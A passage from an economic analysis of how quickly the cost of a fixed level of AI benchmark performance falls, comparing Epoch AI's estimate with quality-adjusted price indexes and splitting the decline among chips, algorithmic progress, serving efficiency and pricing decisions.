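The estimated rate of decline also depends on which prices go into the regression. Cottier and colleagues entered a price only when it changed, so the months after the last drop had no effect on the slope. WeirdML's creator entered the lowest cost every month, even if it hadn't changed. The first and last prices for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, compared with 40-fold for the fitted line. The line is steeper because the price dropped from $15 to $0.13 within six months in the middle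 of the period and then hardly changed.

After these corrections, the broader estimates mostly fall between about 5-fold and 35-fold a year. That range is still wide (1.6 to 3.6 log points), but Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold is near its middle on a log scale.

### The best deal and the usual one

A fixed-score series tracks the lowest price at which any model on the market reaches that score, and some buyers are free to switch to that model. CatalystNeuro wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and identify those that had reused data from a public archive. In August 2026 a full pass cost a little over $100, using a model as capable as the best ones of that spring. In March the same work would have cost several thousand dollars, and CatalystNeuro would have had to settle for a sample of the papers.

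That job was easy to move from one model to another. The cheapest qualifying model may not suit the many buyers who also need speed, or skills that the benchmark doesn't test. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, not only those that offered a new best combination of score and cost, the yearly fall in cost shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond, from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold in mathematics and from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

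The regression gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, so even the slower rates don't describe the average customer. Prices for the same open-weight model also vary between the companies that host it. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest host's price, whereas Cottier and colleagues used the median price when the developer didn't sell access itself.

None of these estimates uses sales records, so they can't show how quickly buyers move to the cheaper models. Developers rarely change a closed model's token price after release, so a company that stays with the same model usually sees no price drop until it switches, when it gets the whole saving at once.

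## Economists' price indexes and the cost of a finished task

The strongest evidence that AI is getting cheaper more slowly than 13-fold a year comes from a price index like those economists build for computers and software. The index fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's 13-fold rate is equivalent to a fall of 92% a year. Both figures come from public list prices and benchmark scores, so most of the disagreement is about how to combine the prices with the scores.

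### Following the same product

Statistical agencies need price indexes to work out how much of a rise in spending is inflation and how much is extra output. If spending on a service doubles while its price halves, people are getting four times as much of it.

The usual method for software is a matched-model index. A statistical agency records the price of each product every month, averages the price changes from one month to the next over all the products on sale in both, and chains the monthly averages together. Because the index compares each product only with itself, a shift toward fancier products doesn't show up as inflation.

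This method breaks down when the improvement comes from new products. Suppose a company sells a small AI model and a large one, then replaces both a year later with better models at the same two prices:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Old small model | $1 | 0 |
| Old large model | $4 | 1.0 |
| New small model | $1 | 1.5 |
| New large model | $4 | 2.5 |

No model's price changes, so a matched-model index stays flat. But a customer who needed the old large model can now get a better one for a quarter of the price.

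A quality-adjusted index is meant to capture that gain. Economists first estimate how much more sellers charge for better products at a given time. In the example, the large model is one unit more capable than the small one and costs four times as much, so each unit of capability multiplies the price by four. The new models are 1.5 units better than the old ones at the same prices, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by a factor of 4^1.5, or 8.

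With real data, a regression does this work:

log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

The coefficient b is the price gradient, or how much more sellers charge for each additional unit of capability. The month effect tracks the price of a model of constant capability. Its change from one month to the next equals the change in average log price minus b times the change in average capability.

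### A quality-adjusted index for AI

Zhu built both kinds of index from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, sold by 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Most of the price history came from web pages saved in the Internet Archive. Economists measured the quality of computers by features such as speed and memory. Zhu instead estimated a single capability number for each of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of these benchmarks are anchors, which link older models to newer ones because both have scores on them.

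About 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07 log points), while the quality-adjusted index fell by 40% a year (0.51 log points), with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. The whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models, not from a lower average list price.

Measured output depends heavily on the choice of index. If spending on AI services doubled in a year, customers would have received 2.1 times as much as before by the matched-model index, 3.3 times as much by the quality-adjusted index, and about 25 times as much by Epoch AI's rate.

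The first version of the paper reported faster declines, of 0.10 for the matched-model index and 0.73 (roughly a halving each year) for the quality-adjusted one. Those figures included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The change of source replaced nearly all the listings in the index. The median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, yet August accounted for about a third of the total measured fall. Zhu dropped August from the main estimate, so 0.51 replaces 0.73 as the quality-adjusted figure.

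The remaining 18 months are still a short, uneven record. Two of the monthly changes account for half of the decline, and the index didn't fall in the last seven months. Starting one month later lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu warns against using it to forecast later prices.

### How the ranking can survive when the index changes

An index built on benchmark scores inherits their faults, including contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data.

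Zhu looked for contamination by checking whether models whose developers could have trained on a benchmark did better on it than other models of equal overall capability. The plan was to compare models released before and after the benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because almost every model in the data is newer than the benchmark. Zhu then compared models by year of release, and the results were inconsistent across years for six of the nine anchors with enough data. The inconsistency may be a sign of contamination, but it isn't proof, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

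GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's main benchmark, is one of the six. If small new models had been trained on some of its questions, part of the price fall on that exam would be spurious. Contamination probably doesn't explain much of Epoch AI's average, because costs also fell steeply on mathematics and games, though those tests could be contaminated too. Zhu had too little data to run the before-and-after check on FrontierMath or chess puzzles.

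Zhu then recalculated capability without the six suspect benchmarks. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. But when the calculation treated each capability estimate as exact, the yearly fall in the index dropped from 0.89 to 0.38 log points. (The first version of the paper put the difference at 0.49.)

Both results can be true because a ranking records only which model is better, while the index also depends on how much better it is. The invented market from earlier shows how this works. Suppose a different set of benchmarks puts more distance between the small and large models but leaves the gap between generations alone:

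| Model | Price per million tokens | Capability, first scale | Capability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old small model | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old large model | $4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| New small model | $1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New large model | $4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The four models are in the same order on both scales. On the second scale, a 4-fold price difference corresponds to 1.4 units of capability, so each unit is worth less. The new models are still 1.5 units better than the old ones, so the quality-adjusted price fall is 4^(1.5 ÷ 1.4), or 4.4-fold, instead of 8-fold.

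Much the same happened in the real data. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months, with or without the six suspect benchmarks. But removing those benchmarks halved the typical price gradient, from 1.00 to 0.48 log points per standard deviation. Multiplying the annual capability gain by the gradient gives a fall of roughly 1.0 log point a year with all the benchmarks and 0.5 without the six, close to the 0.89 and 0.38 that Zhu obtained month by month.

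The effect of the six benchmarks depends on how the analyst handles errors in the capability estimates. The method Zhu committed to in advance repeats the calculation with 20 plausible capability values for each model, which adds noise and weakens the link between capability and price. With this method, the main estimate is 0.51 with all the anchors and 0.34 without the six, a difference that could be due to chance. An alternative correction for the errors gives a clearer difference of 0.40.

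Epoch AI's method avoids the spacing problem because it only checks whether a model reaches the threshold. But it is more exposed to contamination in one respect, because a single cheap model with an inflated score can set the price.

### Why the two rates differ fivefold

In log points, Epoch AI's rate is 2.54 a year and Zhu's is 0.51, a gap of about 2.0. Zhu's estimates vary with the choice of quality scale, but only from 0.34 to 0.89, and even the highest closes less than a fifth of the gap.

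Different time periods don't explain the gap either. Zhu's 18 months fall within the three years that Epoch AI studied, and the index falls more slowly when it starts earlier. One version that begins in February 2024 falls by only 0.26 a year. The contrast is sharpest in 2026, when Zhu's index was flat over the seven months to July, while CatalystNeuro found a 56-fold drop in the cost of one fixed score between February and August.

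The best-supported explanation is that Epoch AI follows the cheapest qualifying model, while Zhu averages prices across the whole market. In Zhu's index, a much cheaper new model is one listing among hundreds, and older models with uncompetitive prices still count while they are on sale.

Gundlach and colleagues' results provide a rough test. When they included every model in their data, rather than only the best deals, the yearly fall was smaller by 0.3 log points on GPQA Diamond, 0.5 on mathematics and 1.1 on software repair. Differences of that size would explain a sixth to a half of the gap.

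How much people use each model may matter even more. Zhu's main index gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. In a check on 56 models with usage data for 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell by 1.94 log points, or 7-fold, with equal weights, and by 3.07, or 22-fold, when models were weighted by their share of tokens. Epoch AI's rate lies between the two. The check suggests that prices fell much faster for models with recorded usage than for all listed models, but it is small and uses a simpler method than the main index, so it isn't conclusive.

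The two studies also price different things, since Zhu's main index leaves out the number of tokens per answer. Nobody has established how much of the gap this explains. The omission widens the gap if new models answer in fewer tokens and narrows it if they reason at greater length.

Another possible explanation is that the cost of answering exam questions falls faster than the cost of longer work. That is still conjecture, and it can't explain much of this gap, because Zhu's main index doesn't price tasks of any length. The evidence from longer tasks is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall on software repair than on mathematics, but based this on only 21 prices. CatalystNeuro estimated a fall of about 30-fold a year, faster than Epoch AI's estimate, using an index that gives multi-step tasks a weight of 34%.

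### Did the price of a completed task stop falling?

In the first version of the paper, Zhu also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu argued that reasoning models had increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. Zhu withdrew this result in the revised version because the data can't support it.

The revised estimates don't even agree on the direction of change:

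| Method | Period | Yearly change in log points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 – July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 – July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 – July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The main weakness is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to all the earlier months. The results therefore don't reflect any earlier changes in a model's token use.

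Taken at face value, all three intervals rule out a price decline as fast as Epoch AI's estimate for the average model on the market. They provide little evidence about the cheapest model, because Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest way to reach some score during those months. The per-task index therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 13-fold figure.

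### Models with lower prices and higher bills

Token counts vary enough that a model with a lower list price can cost more to use. This happened in 32% of the comparisons by Lingjiao Chen, Zou and four colleagues. The share was 21.8% in the first version of their study, from March 2026, which covered fewer kinds of task.

One question from a mathematics contest shows how this happens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved it correctly in a similar way. GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens, which cost about 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash cost less than a quarter as much per token but used 12,335 of them, so its answer cost about 3.7 cents. Almost all of the extra tokens were hidden reasoning.

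To check that reasoning was the main cause, Zou and colleagues recalculated every cost in the paper's first version as if reasoning tokens were free, and the number of reversals fell by 70%. The revised version adds as a second cause that some models take up to ten times as many steps as others on tasks that involve using software or other tools.

In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a general-knowledge test, despite a lower list price. That comparison is less informative than it looks because Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with its extended reasoning switched off. Gemini 3 Flash cost about six times as much as GPT-5.2, which was also reasoning.

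The study also compares costs without holding the score fixed. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes this limitation and that each model ran at only one reasoning setting. It proposes comparing the cost per correct answer instead, which might remove some of the reversals and create new ones.

Even for one model and one question, the cost can vary a lot. When Zou and colleagues ran each contest question six times, the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the worst case 9.7 times as many. Most of this variation averages out over a benchmark with hundreds of questions, but a company budgeting for a few long jobs can't rely on that.

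These comparisons are between models on sale at the same time, so they help estimate how much a customer saves by switching models, but not how fast costs fall. Nous Research found that open-weight models typically use 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. A customer who switches to an open-weight model at a tenth of the token price might therefore cut the cost of an answer by a factor of 2.5 to 7, not 10.

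### Retries, checking and approval

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) gives some support to the objection that finished work also needs retries, checking and human approval. In it, Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, recommends that businesses add up everything a job costs them, including employees' time, human review, retries and rework, and divide the total by the number of tasks that meet their standard. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since it can justify paying more for its flagship model, but the calculation is sound.

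Retries alone don't make the cost of a finished task fall more slowly than the benchmark cost. At a fixed score of 81.25%, a model needs an average of 1.23 attempts per correct answer in both 2024 and 2026. If each attempt becomes 13 times cheaper, so does each correct answer. This assumes that failures are independent and that detecting them costs nothing.

The cost of human checking, by contrast, depends on how many attempts a person has to look at. Suppose a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, and the model tries again whenever the work isn't good enough:

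| | AI cost per attempt | Checking cost per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.00 | $5.00 | 50% | $12.00 |
| AI becomes 12.7 times cheaper | $0.08 | $5.00 | 50% | $10.16 |
| AI becomes more reliable at the same price | $1.00 | $5.00 | 90% | $6.67 |

A year of price declines at Epoch AI's rate saves this business only 15%. A more reliable model saves it 44% without any price cut, because a person has fewer failed attempts to check. If a program could check the work at no cost, the task would initially cost $2.00, and a 12.7-fold fall in the price of AI would reduce that to 16 cents.

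The objection is therefore strongest for jobs where a person has to review everything. It is weak for jobs such as sorting thousands of documents, if the customer can tolerate some errors and checks only a sample.

The argument for benchmarks is that a fixed test at least allows comparison over time. The questions and marking stay the same, so a fall in cost must come from the models or their prices. The cost of finished work is harder to compare because, as AI improves, companies give it harder jobs and change how closely they review the results. Their average cost per task could therefore rise even if every individual job became cheaper.

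That is a good reason to use benchmarks to measure the price of AI, but it doesn't justify applying the 13-fold rate to a company's total costs. Following one workflow over time with a fixed definition of success, as Friar advises, would combine the strengths of both measures. The company would also need to record its reviewers' hours, which AI providers' prices don't include.

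## Why the same performance gets cheaper

The price of an AI model's answer is the product of four quantities:

price per answer = tokens per answer × computation per token × cost of computation × (price ÷ cost of serving)

The price of a task is the number of tokens used, times the computation per token, times the cost per unit of computation, times the ratio of price to cost. Modest declines in all four therefore produce a large one. If each fell 1.9-fold in a year, the price would fall 13-fold. In log points the four contributions add up, so Epoch AI's 2.54 a year can be divided among them. Engineering determines the first three factors, and the seller sets the fourth. AI companies publish little about any of them, so outsiders have to work from chip sales, list prices and the companies' own accounts of their engineering.

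### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI tracks how much computing performance buyers of AI chips get for their money. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Over three years, that compounds to a 3.3-fold gain, while the cost of a fixed benchmark score fell about 2,000-fold. Measured in log points, the gain in performance per dollar was 0.40 a year, about a sixth of the total fall in cost.

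The timing of chip improvements doesn't match the fall in prices well either. Chip performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. But Cottier and colleagues found that the price of fixed scores fell unusually steeply in 2024, so most of that decline must have had other causes.

This series may understate what newer chips do for inference. It uses the peak arithmetic speed on each chip's specification sheet, but a chip running a language model often waits for data from memory. Epoch AI has since built an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent findings, reports that by this measure the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If performance per dollar improved by the same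 extra factor, the ratio of 1.8 between these growth rates, hardware would contribute about 0.97 log points a year instead of 0.40. That is a rough upper figure, because it applies one year's ratio to a three-year trend.

### Less computation per token

To produce a token, a chip has to read a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, from memory and do arithmetic with each of them. Both tasks grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For this reason Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in an online post that preceded their paper, call the number of active parameters the most important factor in the cost of serving a model. A model with a tenth of the parameters costs very roughly a tenth as much per token.

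Developers have several ways to get the same score from fewer parameters. One is distillation, in which a large model writes worked solutions and a smaller one learns to imitate them. The developer needs the large model to produce the examples, but customers can then use the smaller, cheaper one.

Another way to lower the cost is to train a small model for much longer than usual. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed how to divide a training budget between model size and training data to get the best model, but its calculation left out the cost of using the model afterward. A developer that expects billions of queries can lower its total cost by choosing a smaller model and spending more on training it, because it pays for training once but for inference on every query. Today's models are consistently smaller and trained for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, according to the Machine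 Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Developers split much of each layer into separate blocks ("experts"), and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters might use only 20 billion at a time, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense 20-billion-parameter model while storing far more knowledge. Some open-weight developers have scaled up to 384 experts without raising the number of active parameters, according to a forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*.

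The price data are consistent with a real advantage for sparse models at higher scores. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the cheapest open-weight model at each score on GPQA Diamond. Dense models were cheapest at low scores, but their scores leveled off at about 60%. Above that, the cheapest models were mostly sparse. But the sparse models also tend to be newer and probably benefit from better data and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from sparsity.

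### More tokens from the same chip

The cost of a token also depends on how well the seller uses its chips. Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters, each stored in 8 bits, for a total of 50 gigabytes. A chip that reads 5,000 gigabytes a second from memory needs 10 milliseconds to read them all, and it has to do this again for every token. With a single user, it produces 100 tokens a second. If the chip costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost $8.33.

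Batching spreads this cost over many users. Once the chip has read a parameter, it can apply that parameter to 64 people's requests almost as quickly as to one. With 64 requests, the chip produces 6,400 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost 13 cents. Real savings are smaller, because each conversation takes up its own memory and the arithmetic eventually becomes the bottleneck. Large batches can also make each user wait longer. Sparse models need especially heavy traffic, since different users' tokens go to different experts and the seller has to keep every expert loaded.

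Lower numerical precision shortens the reading time. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the chip has to read, though it can make the answers worse. Epoch AI's chip series leaves this gain out because it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at half the precision therefore shows no improvement.

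Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token at a time. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens while reading its parameters only once.

Caching avoids repeated computation. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, and the seller can reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. Coding agents resend the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that reading stored text accounts for 96–99% of token expenditure in this kind of work. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but cut the price of stored input from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. This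 halves the bill for a job with 100 stored tokens for every output token. Woolf estimates that the typical saving is 70–75%.

Caching saves little on exam benchmarks because each question is new. Gundlach and colleagues ignored cached tokens when they priced their GPQA Diamond runs, because there were about 20 times fewer of them than other tokens. But cached tokens were a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified, where a model works through a software problem in many steps. Epoch AI's five tests all use question-and-answer or puzzle formats, so its 13-fold rate probably misses most of the savings from caching.

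### Fewer tokens per answer

Reasoning models can also learn to reach the same result with fewer tokens. Jean-Stanislas Denain gives the clearest example in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million.

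Token use fell 8.6-fold in eight months, but the cost fell only about 3-fold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. A more capable model can reach a solution in fewer steps, but if it is also larger, each step requires more computation. Shorter reasoning and smaller models therefore partly work against each other, and multiplying the largest reduction in tokens by the largest reduction in model size would overstate the total saving.

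A 3-fold fall in eight months is about 5-fold a year. That is at the low end of the 5- to 10-fold range that Denain considered typical, and well below the 16- to 19-fold that Epoch AI later measured for mathematics. But FrontierMath costs fell in a few large steps, and this comparison ends before the big drop in mid-2026.

Denain also gives reasons why the fall might slow. Below some size, a model probably can't act as a capable general agent, however well its developer distills it. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so estimates based on benchmarks may exaggerate the saving.

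Reasoning doesn't get shorter in every new model. Artificial Analysis found in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in the summer of 2026, used 15,000 tokens per task at maximum effort, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. A buyer who wants a fixed score gets most of the saving by running the newer model at a lower effort setting or moving to a smaller model.

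### How much is algorithmic

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean all technical gains that don't come from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it from the prices of open-weight models. Any company with suitable hardware can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them. A fall in the price of a fixed score then has to come from cheaper computation or from needing less of it. The researchers divided out the fall in hardware prices and counted the rest as algorithmic progress.

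| Fall per year, best deals only | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open-weight models, hardware divided out | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |

Their estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year comes from the bottom row. The two tests agree closely, but the 90% intervals for both are wide, ranging from 1.5-fold to nearly 7-fold.

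The method assumes that the markup on open-weight models, whatever its size, stayed about the same between April 2024 and November 2025. If hosts started with comfortable profits and lost them to competition, the true figure is below three. The method also assumes that open-weight models improve along the same path as closed ones, a few months to a year behind. If OpenAI or Anthropic has serving methods that the hosts lack and has been widening its lead, the figure is too low for that company.

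The hardware correction matters less. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43 because they assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year. But the source they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing by 1.3, for a result of about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% gives 3.1-fold.

The choice of models matters much more. When every open-weight model is included, not only the cheapest for their score, the yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond shrinks to 1.2-fold, which is less than the hardware improvement alone. This is more likely because many developers were aiming at speed or at skills the exam doesn't test than because the average open-weight model came to need more computation for a given score. The threefold rate describes the cheapest way to get a score, which is also what Epoch AI measures.

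In an earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of hardware more neatly. They collected nearly all their prices in May 2025, for both old and new models, so every host was using the hardware of that time. The price of the cheapest open-weight model at a given level of general knowledge fell 7- to 28-fold a year, averaging about 12-fold. A regression on a broader set of models gave only 3- to 4-fold. These rates are based on prices per token, so they don't account for newer models' longer answers, which may be why some are so much higher than the paper's.

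### Evidence from training

Two other sources seem relevant but are mainly about training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls. It first compares Meta's Llama models of different sizes, trained by the same recipe, to measure how much ability extra training computation adds. It then attributes any further improvement in leading models to better methods. Its central estimate is a 6-fold fall a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

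By the usual rule of thumb, which Gundlach and colleagues also use, the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computation needed to train it, because extra training computation goes partly into a larger model and partly into more data. A 6-fold saving in training would therefore make each token about 2.4 times cheaper to produce. This agrees reasonably well with the threefold estimate, given how uncertain both are. But the rule doesn't hold for the models that matter most here, because developers deliberately overtrain small models to make them cheap to run. The researchers also left distilled models out of their estimate.

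Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If estimates for other recent models are also too high, studies that rely on them understate algorithmic progress, because developers reached the same ability with less computation than the studies assume. This makes rapid algorithmic progress more believable, but it isn't direct evidence about the cost of an answer.

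### The price cut on GPT-5.6 Luna

A single decision by a seller can change the figures substantially. OpenAI launched Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, on July 9, 2026, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On July 30, it cut both prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. The model stayed the same, so neither training nor model size can explain the cut.

Epoch AI's lead example is the fall from 30 cents a question with o3 to $0.0004 with Luna. Roodman and Bye don't say which of Luna's two prices they used, but a rough calculation points to the lower one. Dividing 30 cents by 725 gives a more exact cost of $0.00041 a question. Assume that a question from GPQA Diamond, with its four possible answers and instructions, takes 250 input tokens:

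| | Launch price | Price after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 250 input tokens | $0.00025 | $0.00005 |
| Amount left for output | $0.00016 | $0.00036 |
| Output tokens this buys | about 27 | about 300 |

Twenty-seven tokens are enough to state an answer and little else. Three hundred tokens leave room for a few steps of reasoning, which a small model probably needs to score 75% on a PhD-level exam. The dates also fit, since Roodman and Bye date the new price to "just under 18 months" after January 31, 2025, and July 30, 2026, is one day short of 18 months.

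If Epoch AI did use the lower price, the cut accounts for a factor of 5 in the 725-fold fall, or 24% of it on a log scale. At the launch price, the same answers would have cost about 0.2 cents each, and the fall would have been 145-fold. Epoch AI's most dramatic example would then have been fairly ordinary, close to the 136-fold fall over 18 months that its own pattern of fast early declines implies.

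OpenAI's own comparison is just as sensitive to which of Luna's prices is used. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. At Luna's launch price, it would have been 30% of their cost, a 3.3-fold fall.

OpenAI attributes the cut to efficiency, and it described the engineering a day earlier in OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Its engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol itself for much of the work:

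- Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. Together with other kernel improvements, this lowered the cost of serving by 20%.
- Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model for speculative decoding, which made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient.
- Engineers spread requests more evenly across data centers, chips and parts of the model, so that less hardware sat idle. OpenAI describes the saving as dramatic but gives no figure.
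- They tuned batch sizes and memory use separately for different kinds of work, where they had previously relied on general rules.
- The software that runs OpenAI's agents now adds new material only at the end of a conversation, so that everything before it stays in the cache. It also limits the output of each tool to 10,000 tokens by default.

The two quantified improvements, a 20% lower cost and 15% more tokens for the same effort, together reduce the cost of a token by about 30% at most, or 1.4-fold. For lower costs alone to justify an 80% (5-fold) price cut, other improvements would have to contribute another 3.5-fold. Better load balancing could have provided part of that, especially if Luna had been running on half-idle machines.

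The prices of the other two models make a purely technical explanation hard to believe. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20% and left Sol's token prices unchanged. Improvements to shared serving software should have lowered the cost of running all three models. Terra's cut is close to the published savings, but Luna's is far larger.

Luna also faced by far the strongest competition. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. Luna's output cost 21 times as much at launch and about 4 times as much after the cut. Woolf points out that on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese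 models, and notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, whereas this one came after three weeks.

OpenAI most likely launched Luna with a high margin, then cut the price by giving up most of that margin, with some help from lower costs. A seller can do this without losing money on each token, but it can't keep doing it. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that competition lowers prices only until they reach the competitive level, while technical progress can go on for longer.

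There is better evidence that some later price cuts came from technical improvements. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, with input and output prices 20% lower than Opus 5's, it said that the new model "requires less compute to serve". Woolf estimates that using it costs 40–60% less in total than using Opus 5, because Anthropic also cut the price of stored input. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna the same day at half the price of its predecessor. The two companies were clearly watching each other, and a company can cut prices both to respond to a rival and because its own costs have fallen.

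### Are investors paying for the fall?

Nils Lehr's objection that investors subsidize AI prices concerns the last of the four quantities, the ratio of price to cost. It can explain a continuing fall only if that ratio keeps shrinking. In this invented example, the cost of serving falls 5-fold every year:

| | Cost of serving | Price if buyers always pay half | Price if buyers pay all, then half, then a quarter |
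|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Year 2 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Year 3 | $4 | $2 | $1 |
| Fall per year | 5-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold |

A growing subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs, but the share of the cost that buyers pay would have to halve every year to turn a 5-fold annual fall in cost into a 10-fold annual fall in price. Buyers who started out paying the full cost would be paying about 3% of it after five years.

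OpenAI's losses are large, but far smaller than a subsidy of that kind would require. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. To break even with the same usage, it would have had to charge about 2.1 times as much. Even if it had charged the full cost in 2023 and this entire loss were a subsidy to paying customers, the underlying cost would still have fallen about 10-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

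Even that overstates the subsidy, because an operating loss includes the cost of research, training new models and serving free ChatGPT users. A company can profit on every token it sells and still lose billions developing its next model. Any losses in 2023 would also reduce the effect, since only growth in the subsidy can contribute to the fall in price.

Company-wide losses can't rule out a large subsidy on one product. OpenAI could be selling Luna below cost and making up the loss with Sol. A price series that follows only the cheapest model would then track the subsidized product. Nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to check this.

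The prices of open-weight models are a better test of whether serving costs have really fallen. The companies that host these models mostly didn't pay to develop them, and they have less reason than OpenAI to sell at a loss to win users for future models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a fixed score from open-weight models still fell 4.6-fold a year on science and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Hosts may also be using investors' money to sell at a loss, and the researchers excluded models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotions. But it is hard to see how hosts' losses could have grown fast enough to explain such a large fall. The cost of serving a model at a fixed level of performance therefore probably did fall at least 4- or 5-fold a year.

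Lehr's objection could account for more of the rest. The gap between 4.6-fold and Epoch AI's 12.7-fold is a factor of 2.8 a year, which compounds to 21-fold over three years. If a growing subsidy alone explained it, buyers would have had to pay the full cost in 2023 and less than 5% of it in 2026, and sellers' losses would be about 20 times their revenue. A change from profit to loss could explain more of the gap. If sellers charged twice the cost of serving in 2023 and half of it in 2026, prices would have fallen an extra 1.6-fold a year, which is a little under half of the gap on a log scale.

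### What remains unattributed

Together, the chip series and the open-weight prices give a rough breakdown of Epoch AI's yearly fall. The algorithmic part here is the 4.6-fold fall for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond divided by the 1.49-fold improvement in chips.

| | Fall per year | Log points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips per dollar | 1.5-fold | 0.40 | 16% |
| Algorithmic progress (smaller and sparser models, better serving, shorter answers) | 3.1-fold | 1.13 | 44% |
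| Unattributed | 2.8-fold | 1.01 | 40% |
| Epoch AI's total | 12.7-fold | 2.54 | 100% |

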